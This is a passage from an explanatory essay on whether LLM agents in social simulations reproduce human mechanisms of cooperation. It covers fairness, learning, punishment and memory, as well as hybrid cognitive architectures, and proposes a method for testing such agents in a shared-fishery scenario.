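This fits what people do. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round when they couldn't punish one another. The formula leaves out intentions, though, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that people care whether someone meant to be unkind.

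A typical agent has no fixed weights for fairness, only the dispositions its model acquired in training and perhaps a persona that mentions kindness. In Huynh and colleagues' game, almost every Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player contributed exactly an equal share. This looks very fair, but inequity aversion can't explain the contributions at zero risk. A token contributed there returns nothing, so a fair-minded player would contribute only if β, the weight on being ahead of others, were above 1. Fehr and Schmidt rule this out, because such a player would throw away a dollar to be less far ahead.

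*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of strategic games, concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. A single missing preference probably can't explain both fairer play and play closer to equilibrium, because in a public goods game fairness favours contributing and the selfish equilibrium is to contribute nothing.

### Learning from rewards

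People also cooperate more or less depending on how it has worked out for them. A simple model of this kind of learning is

new value = old value + λ × (reward − old value)

where λ is the speed of learning. If Ruth expects 30 tokens when she contributes but gets 20, and λ is 0.2, her expectation falls to 28. If it happens again, it falls to 26.4. Such changes can build up into a habit that lasts after she has forgotten the individual rounds. Similarly, people who guess which of two buttons will light up gradually come to favour the one that lights up more often.

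The parameters of the language model behind an agent usually stay fixed during a simulation. When the agent earns a reward, the program only adds a line to its history, such as "You earned 20 tokens". The model can still adapt to that line. For example, agents in the naming game usually switched letters after a mismatch. But if the program later removes the line and no summary preserves the lesson, the agent goes back to its earlier behaviour. That may be why agents without memory in *The Energy Society* kept attempting hard jobs.

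### Giving when others give

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. This helps explain why contributions tend to fall over time. Suppose three players each give the average of what the other players gave in the last round, and a fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 12 tokens, they each give 8 in the next round, then 5.3, then 3.6, even though none of them has become less willing to match the others.

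Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this pattern in Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In one test, the prompt stated the others' average contribution and asked how much the agent would contribute. For each extra token in that average, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

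In the full ten-round game, however, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, whereas people's fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Apparently, the large model could answer a single question like a conditional cooperator even though its groups didn't follow the human pattern. Teo concludes that the models don't update their beliefs during the game. Teo tested only the Qwen 2.5 family, so this may not hold for other models.

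The Llama 4 agents in the networked Prisoner's Dilemma reproduced the early decline in average human cooperation, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that the agents followed very different rules from people when responding to their neighbours. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the typical gap between the agents' and people's chances of cooperating was about 40 percentage points after a player had cooperated and 24 after it had defected. After players had defected, having more cooperative neighbours changed the agents' chance of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's.

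### Punishment and reputation

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources without a central government or private ownership. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where farmers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine. The official's share partly solves the problem Axelrod found in his simulation, that people lose something by punishing others and each would prefer to leave it to someone else.

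In laboratory experiments, many people punish even without such an incentive. Fehr and Gächter (2000) explain in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that people dislike being the "sucker", so cooperators may pay to punish free-riders. In that line of research, about 80% of participants contributed everything in the last round when punishment was possible.

Inequity aversion explains how this can work. In the group with three contributors and one free-rider, suppose each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the free-rider. If the contributors spend 2.5 tokens each, the free-rider loses 22.5, and all four end up with 21.5. The free-rider would have got 32 by contributing. Ruth, with α = 1 and β = 0.7, would rather spend her 2.5 tokens than leave the punishment to the other two contributors, because the free-rider would then stay ahead of her.

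Fehr and Gächter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, found that people punished defectors even without material gain, and identified anger and other negative emotions towards them as the immediate cause. Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002), in *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, describe a broader tendency to cooperate when treated fairly and to punish those who don't cooperate.

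An agent told only to maximise its own score has no reason to punish anyone in the last round, so the prompt itself excludes the human motive to punish without personal gain. Many agents that can punish use the option differently from people. Chat models in the game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues preferred rewarding to punishing. Teo reports that the option to punish had no effect on cooperation among Qwen 2.5 agents, and that they sometimes punished contributors. However, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did better in the donor game when they could punish, so some models can use punishment productively.

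Reputation works in a similar way, because a person with a bad name may lose friends, customers or a place in the group. An agent's reputation is a record that the program shows to others, and it usually disappears when the experiment ends. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* varied whether contributions were public and whether agents knew when the game would end. This combination could show whether agents value a good reputation for its later benefits, because if they do, making contributions public should have less effect in a round they know is the last.

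### Knowing what others know

Trust depends on working out why someone did something. Suppose a group of fishers agrees on a catch limit while Bob is away, and the next day he exceeds it. If the others remember that Bob missed the meeting, they can tell him about the limit. If they assume he knew, they may punish him and lose a willing partner. Psychologists call the ability to track what others know, want and believe *theory of mind*.

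An agent usually has no separate record of what each of the others knows. The model has to infer this from the prompt, which may lack the relevant memory if the program did not retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues reviewed studies with conflicting results on how well models do this. Some found that GPT-4 could infer mental states much as people do, while another found that it sometimes failed to update its beliefs after simple evidence. Models newer than GPT-4 may do better.

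People also differ in how many steps of other people's reasoning they anticipate. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, someone who expects random guesses averaging 50 picks 33, and someone who expects others to reason that way picks 22. Human guesses are spread over several steps, with an average of 36.7 in the original experiment. Teo's largest Qwen model guessed about 44.4 almost every time, so a group of its copies would lack the differences in reasoning that make people hard to predict.

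Better predictions don't necessarily lead to cooperation. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated fishery, agents that expected overfishing tried to fish before the others did. To trust each other, people also need a reason to expect restraint, such as a promise, a shared history or a reputation.

### Could the behaviour exist without the mechanism?

There is a serious argument that these gaps may not matter. Human writing is full of people who hold grudges, forgive, share and retaliate. To predict such text well, a model has to learn when people do these things. It may then respond to situations as people do without the mechanisms, such as hunger or anger, that produce those responses in people.

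Some results support this. Teo's largest model responded to a stated average much as people do, although it had no stake in the result. Durupinar's crowd simulation had no rule for passing emotions between agents, yet alarm spread outwards from the first frightened agents. That result depended on which model Durupinar used, and the simulation has not yet been checked against data from real crowds.

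A tide table can predict high water from past records without representing the moon's gravity, and that is enough for a sailor. But if engineers build a barrier across the bay, the old records may no longer apply, and someone who understands the forces involved has a better chance of predicting the new tides. Researchers can similarly change an experiment's conditions in ways that would alter human behaviour for a known reason, and see whether the agents' behaviour changes too.

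Huynh and colleagues made several such changes, including varying the risk and placing one model with five scripted partners. Once the group had reached the target or could no longer reach it, further contributions were wasted. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing at that point. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen3-235B contributed another 12.1 units on average and Grok 4.20 another 11.1. Arithmetic errors may explain some of the waste when the target had already been met, since the agents had to add up the total themselves.

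The researchers also asked the models whether contributing an equal share or contributing nothing would earn more. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. A model can therefore identify the better strategy without following it, which is a problem for anyone who validates agents by interviewing them.

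When Teo removed the game's fixed end, the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more, which is a sensible response. But when the prompt identified the last round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one setting, whereas people typically give somewhat less. Teo notes that stronger models in another benchmark did defect in the last round, so the lack of a drop here may reflect the limits of the models Teo tested.

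The human theories suggest further tests:

- **Memory:** keep the same betrayal in an agent's history but vary how long ago it happened and how often it was repeated. If agents behave as ACT-R predicts for people, a single old offence should matter much less than a repeated one.
- **Fairness:** change the return from each contributed token. In one human experiment, 83% of participants contributed nothing in the last round when the return was 0.3, compared with 57% when it was 0.75. Inequity aversion predicts a change in this direction, because the β needed to contribute falls from 0.7 to 0.25.
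- **Learning:** let an agent gain experience, then remove the record of it. A learned habit should survive, but behaviour that depends on text in the prompt should not.
- **Beliefs:** have two agents break the same rule, only one of which has heard it. Agents that track knowledge should respond differently to them.

Researchers would need to use new stories and payoffs, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the original experiments. If agents matched people across many such changes, the missing mechanism would matter little for predicting behaviour in similar situations. It would still matter for explaining human behaviour, because a program that punishes at the right moments doesn't explain why anger leads people to punish.

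## How could agents be built on cognitively plausible mechanisms?

A designer who wants an agent to forget, learn from rewards or avoid unfair outcomes can describe the mechanism in a prompt, train the model on human choices, or implement the mechanism in ordinary code. Researchers have tried all three, often in combination.

### What to leave to the language model

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA; Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) classifies an agent's parts. Working memory holds what the agent is using now. Long-term memory holds past events (episodic), general knowledge (semantic) and ways of doing things (procedural). Some actions affect the outside world, while others are internal, such as retrieving a memory, reasoning or storing a lesson. In each cycle the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

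Smallville fits this scheme well. Its observations are episodic memories, its reflections are mostly semantic ones, and its prompts and code are procedural. But CoALA doesn't require any part to work as it does in people, so an agent can have an episodic memory that never fades.

Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and the similar Soar are stricter, because they commit their users to particular ways of remembering, choosing and learning. In a hybrid, the architecture does this work and the language model handles language. Here is how one decision might go in a shared fishery, with numbers chosen for illustration:

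1. At the evening meeting, Carl tells Ana that he will take only 10 tonnes. The language model turns his remark into a record that the program can use.
2. The program calculates how active Ana's memories of Carl are. She thought about a promise he kept one month ago and three months ago, which gives an activation of ln(1 + 3^−0.5) = 0.46. She thought about one he broke only once, two months ago, which gives −0.35. After adding some noise, the program will probably retrieve the kept promise.
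3. Ana now expects Carl to keep his word, so two rules apply. "Keep to the limit" has a learned value of 9, and "take two tonnes extra" has a value of 8. With a typical choice formula, 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 9)), she keeps to the limit 73% of the time.
4. She catches 10 tonnes. With a learning speed of 0.2, the value of keeping to the limit rises from 9 to 9.2.
5. The language model writes what Ana says at the next meeting.

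The learned value would remain even if a researcher deleted the record of that month. But each time Ana takes 12 tonnes, the value of taking extra rises, first to 8.8 and then to 9.44. She would soon learn to overfish unless the designer also counts the loss of future fish against the larger catch. How far ahead a fisher looks is a psychological assumption, but this design at least makes it explicit.

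Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point to another advantage, which is that these architectures rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of cognition allows memories to become more available simply because time has passed, or actions to grow stronger without reward. A researcher who observes such behaviour has therefore learned that the theory is wrong. (Several of these critics work on ACT-R, so their preference for it isn't surprising.)

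A hybrid agent works well only if its parts pass information to each other accurately. If the language model records Carl's joke as a promise, the memory module will store that mistake, however realistically it simulates human memory. The language model may also recognise the fishery scenario and write Ana's speeches to fit it.

### Instructions based on theory

It takes much less work to leave the decision to the language model and base its instructions on a tested theory. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) illustrate why the theory matters with an example of people sharing $20. An agent told to "randomly offer between $6 and $9" might match the human offers perfectly, but that instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both cases.

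They tested the idea on the 11-to-20 game, in which a player earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. In level-k theory, which they used, a player who doesn't think about the other asks for 20, a player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, and so on. GPT-4o without special instructions chose 19 in 87% of trials, far more often than people did.

Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts describing different depths of reasoning, then looked for the mixture of prompts that best matched 108 human choices. If P is the human distribution, P_θ the distribution that prompt θ produces and w_θ the share of agents given that prompt, they minimised

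d(P, Σ w_θ P_θ)

where d measures the distance between the two distributions and the shares add up to 1. In the best mixture, 47% of agents varied between one and three steps of reasoning and 34% between none and five. Most of the rest picked low numbers at random.

This mixture also predicted behaviour in two variants of the game that were not used to choose it. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the error fell from 0.93 to 0.15 in one and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other. Prompts without a relevant theory did badly. When the researchers offered historical figures instead, the procedure gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar and still matched people poorly. Agents that each always picked one fixed number matched the original data perfectly but failed on the variants.

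For the largest test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320 new games with different number ranges, bonuses and rules. In some, both players could earn the bonus together, and in others only one could. They had 4,500 people play one game each. The agents, fixed months earlier, assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, 1.38 times as much as game-theoretic equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as an established model of human reasoning did.

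This is strong evidence for the method, because the games were new and the sample was random. But it covers only GPT-4o and people's first choice in each game. Nobody talked, built a reputation or punished anyone, so the result doesn't show that the same agents would sustain a fishery the way people do.

### Training on human choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) relied on data instead of a chosen theory. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made 10.7 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, keeping the original network fixed and adjusting only added parameters equal to 0.15% of the total. The training counted only errors in predicting the human responses, not the experiments' instructions.

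Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They report the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to what people did. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each task. These scores correspond to giving the actual choice a probability of roughly 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

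It also did well on tasks outside its training data:

| New test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, after training on two or on more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The critics accept that Centaur predicts human behaviour well but deny that it explains it. In a test that Bowers (2025) described, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, whereas people can usually hold fewer than ten in mind. It also gave accurate answers in one millisecond when asked to respond that quickly. *Centaur: A model without a theory* therefore objects that Binz and colleagues didn't test the model severely enough, since they compared it with people on typical tasks. The digit test is more severe because it checks whether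 the model fails where people fail.

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could probably learn any data with some statistical regularity, including data no human could produce. They also note that its parameters outnumber the choices it learned from by about 7,000 to one. That comparison is a little unfair because most of the parameters came from earlier training on ordinary text, but even the parameters added for Centaur outnumber the choices by about ten to one.

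Another possibility is that the model predicts the next answer from patterns in the previous ones and makes little use of the task information. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises this concern. Researchers can test for it by removing the information a person would need and checking whether the predictions get worse.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a guide to developing theories, and a good predictor can serve that purpose by showing how much of people's behaviour a theory has missed. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues against treating a model's match to human behaviour as proof that it works like a human mind.

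A more practical limitation for a simulated society is that Centaur's parameters, like those of other language models, stay fixed while the agents interact. Small errors may also build up once agents react to one another. Binz and colleagues fed the model's own choices back into it in three experiments and got human-like patterns, but none of these experiments involved groups managing a common resource.

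### Needs, biases and justified rule-breaking

Other designers add particular motives. AgentSociety (2025), a simulator run with more than 10,000 agents, gives each agent needs such as food, rest, safety and company, based on Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The levels of these needs change during the simulation, and an unmet need prompts the agent to plan how to satisfy it. This gives the agent a reason to act that persists from one prompt to the next. The developers compared the simulation's response to events such as a hurricane with real-world findings. A match for the whole system doesn't show what the needs contributed. Finding that out would require a comparison with the same agents without them.

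CoBRA, a toolkit presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, controls the strength of an agent's biases, such as the tendency to follow a crowd. Designers usually write an instruction such as "you are easily influenced" and hope that the model interprets it correctly. CoBRA instead puts the agent through classic social-science experiments, scores the strength of its bias, and adjusts the agent until the score reaches a chosen level. An agent tuned on a famous experiment still needs testing in other situations, because it may show the bias only where it recognises the experiment.

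Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, provide a good reason to measure dispositions in this way. They wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking unfair results, all meant to express the same attitude, and gave them to agents in a public goods game. Half the versions made agents contribute less often.

A cooperative agent also needs to know when to break a rule. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built agents that run a red light to escape a fire but not to get to a meeting on time. The model scores five things from 1 to 100: the risk of getting caught, what others are doing, what others would approve of, the benefit of breaking the rule, and the legitimacy of breaking it. Legitimacy depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a legal alternative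 exists. If the legitimacy score is below a threshold based on the agent's persona, the agent must obey, however large the benefit.

The researchers tested this in a version of Smallville with traffic lights. The table shows the results for GPT-4o over five runs of each scenario.

| Behaviour | Full system | Without the legitimacy threshold | Smallville's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a traffic rule to escape the fire | 81% | – | 12% |
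| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed an officer's instructions | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied a jaywalker when late | 4% | 39% | 58% |

Smallville's importance rating, designed around events such as break-ups, gave a nearby fire only about 29 out of 100, and agents carried on chatting while the kitchen burned. The 12% is therefore not a sign of respect for the law. PAVE's severity score for the fire averaged 86.5, so some of PAVE's advantage may come from recognising a fire as dangerous. The researchers could check this by giving PAVE's score to the Smallville agents.

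The threshold is also just an instruction in the prompt, which the model might not follow exactly. A single line of code could enforce it. The prompt for assessing risk also told the model to weigh the chance of detection by the officer's distance. This engineered the result that violations became rarer near an officer, although Yehia and colleagues report that this happened "without being targeted to do so". The result is still realistic, since it matches studies of real policing.

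### Borrowing rules from evolution

De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, put more of the decision into equations. Forty agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each has a tendency to cooperate, σ, between 0 and 1, which changes after every round:

new σ = (1 − γ)σ + γ(0.40S + 0.35R + 0.25L)

Here γ is the speed of learning, S pulls the agent towards neighbours that are doing better, R depends on its own earnings, and L reflects the language model's advice. Suppose an agent has σ = 0.55 and γ = 0.15. If S is 0.64, R is 0.58 and L is 0.66, the part in brackets is 0.62 and the new σ is only 0.56, so one piece of advice can't turn a defector into a full cooperator.

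The peak cooperation rates reported in the abstract, 80% with the equations and 55% when the language model's advice alone determined σ, come from a single pair of runs. Over ten pairs, cooperation in the last ten rounds averaged 60.8% with the equations and 59.6% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The equations did clearly change how much cooperation varied over time, which De Curtò and de Zarzà see as a healthy ability to adapt.

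The starting tendency mattered far more. When agents began with an average σ of 0.20 instead of 0.55, final cooperation fell to about 26%. Replacing Llama 3.3 70B with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B reduced cooperation from 60% to 34%. A simple learning program without a language model reached 73% cooperation, although the researchers note that it received a convenient summary of its situation.

The earnings term has a more basic problem. In this game, a player gets 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 if both cooperate. The formula

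R = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8(p − 2)))

where p is the average payoff per neighbour, makes any well-paid agent more cooperative, whatever it did to earn the money. A defector that exploits all its neighbours has R = 0.92, while a cooperator among cooperators has R = 0.69. People who learn from rewards would draw the opposite lesson from successful cheating. The agents also cooperate by default if the program can't read the language model's answer. The theory's name is on the architecture, but some of the cooperation is in the plumbing.

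### The fairness-minded fisher

Any built-in mechanism may be an indirect way of engineering cooperation. If a designer gives every agent a conscience and the agents then behave well, the conscience may just be equivalent to an instruction to cooperate. But banning all dispositions would go too far, since people who share a fishery have dispositions too.

A workable rule is that a designer may specify individual dispositions but not the group outcome. Schelling's simulation follows this rule because it specified only that each individual wanted half its neighbours to be like itself, and segregated blocks formed as a result.

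Suppose Ana is one of five fishers on GovSim's full lake, where each can safely take 10 tonnes. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the strength of her dislike of having more than others is β = 0.7. If the others take 10 tonnes each and she takes 11, she gains 1, but being one tonne ahead of each of the other four lowers her utility by (β/4) × 4 = 0.7. She is still 0.3 better off. Since β is always below 1 in their theory, fairness alone would never stop her from taking more this month.

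Now suppose she looks one month further ahead. Taking 12 tonnes now and sharing next month's cut would leave her 1.2 tonnes better off and each of the others 0.8 worse off, a gap of 2. Her satisfaction changes by

1.2 − 2β = −0.2

and she does better to hold back. The same disposition leads to overfishing or restraint, depending on her foresight and on what she expects the others to do. Five fair-minded fishers could also take 20 tonnes each and empty the lake with perfect equality. A preference for fairness therefore passes the test.

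Other instructions are harder to defend:

| Instruction | Does it specify the outcome? |
|---|---|
| "You dislike having much more or less than the others" | No. Equal shares can save the lake or empty it |
| "You take about what you expect the others to take" | No. The group can settle on a high or a low catch |
| "You want the lake to last" | Largely. The fishers share the goal before they meet, though they still have to work out how to reach it |
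| "You never take more than 10 tonnes" | Yes. Five such fishers save the lake without interacting |

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this rule in practice. They add one sentence about a disposition to every agent's profile and compare the group with a matched one without it. In their public goods game, four players could pay to punish one another over ten rounds. Across 268 comparisons with four models, the sentence about unfairness led to 4.6 more punishments per game, but had no clear effect on how often agents contributed. (The sample sentence mentions only the dislike of having less, so it leaves out the half of fairness that restrains Ana.)

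Giving agents a willingness to punish at a cost added 15.6 punishments per game, but they contributed slightly less often. Telling them "You put in about what you expect the others to put in" raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12 percentage points, from a baseline of 84.8%. Telling them to take the most profitable option lowered it by 78.6 points. Although wanting money is an individual disposition, it nearly determines the outcome in a game this simple, so researchers shouldn't describe the resulting collapse in contributions as emergent.

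Timing can help tell the difference. In another of their games, agents changed groups after every round, and the sentence "You tend to do what the people around you were doing" increased contributions by 1.76 credits out of 20. The increase was already there in the first round, before any agent had seen what others did, so it began as a response to the sentence rather than as generosity spreading between agents.

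### A plan for testing the fisher

A researcher who wants to claim that fairness helps Ana's group cooperate could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the disposition, the measure of success and the expected effect before running the experiment. Set aside some human data that will play no part in building the agents.
2. Run the fishery with a neutral prompt, with the fairness sentence, and with its reverse, such as "You enjoy having more than the others." A sentence of similar length about something irrelevant is a useful control. If all four groups do equally well, fairness isn't the cause.
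3. Ask each model which experiment the prompt resembles and how it usually ends. Then change the story and the numbers, and see whether the behaviour survives. A model can recognise an experiment without saying so, which is why the second step matters more than the first.
4. Remove each mechanism in turn, such as fairness, fading memory or learning from rewards. Remove it for the whole run, and not just for a final interview as in Smallville.
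5. Repeat everything with several models and wordings, and with the sentence in different places. When Liu and colleagues moved their unfairness sentence from the end of the profile to near the beginning, its effect dropped by 10.9 percentage points.
6. Compare the group with agents that fish alone or can't see one another. Whatever they already do in the first month can't have come from the group.
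7. Predict how people will respond to a change the agents have never faced, such as a smaller lake or a ban on talking. Publish the prediction before collecting the human data.
8. Give the same task to a simple rule-based model, for example one in which each fisher takes last month's average catch and cuts back when the stock falls. If it predicts people just as well, the language model has added conversation but not understanding.

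The number of runs needed depends on the question. Liu and colleagues could identify the strongest of their five dispositions from eight comparisons. With 40, their verdicts on all five matched those from the full data about 80% of the time, and even with 268 they matched only 94% of the time. A weak effect, such as that of fairness, therefore needs far more runs than a strong one, such as that of greed, and a single run that ends well is very weak evidence.

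### What each extra part costs

Each added mechanism increases the number of runs this plan needs. An agent with five optional parts has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions. Ten runs of each version with four models would take 1,280 runs, without testing any changes to the wording. Removing one part at a time needs only six versions and 240 runs, but it can miss parts that matter only together, as foresight and fairness do for Ana.

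The more serious problem is that adding parts weakens the explanation. Each part brings settings that a designer can adjust until the simulation matches the data, and a model with enough settings can match almost anything. Manning and Horton's fixed-number agents had ten adjustable shares for ten possible answers, so their perfect fit was guaranteed and therefore uninformative. If an agent has needs, moods, biases, a conscience and a fading memory, a designer can usually find one combination of settings that explains why the lake survived and another that would have explained its collapse.

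An agent can also be too simple. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's network, agents that only imitated successful neighbours ended up cooperating 11% of the time, so one well-known mechanism on its own may be a poor model of a group. A sensible approach is to start with the simplest agent that can do the task and keep a new part only if it improves predictions of data not used to build the agent. Parts with settings that psychologists have already measured in people, such as ACT-R's rate of forgetting, are safer additions because the designer has less freedom to adjust them. A version of Ana with three such parts may be less lifelike than one with ten, but if her lake collapses, a researcher has a much better chance of finding out why.
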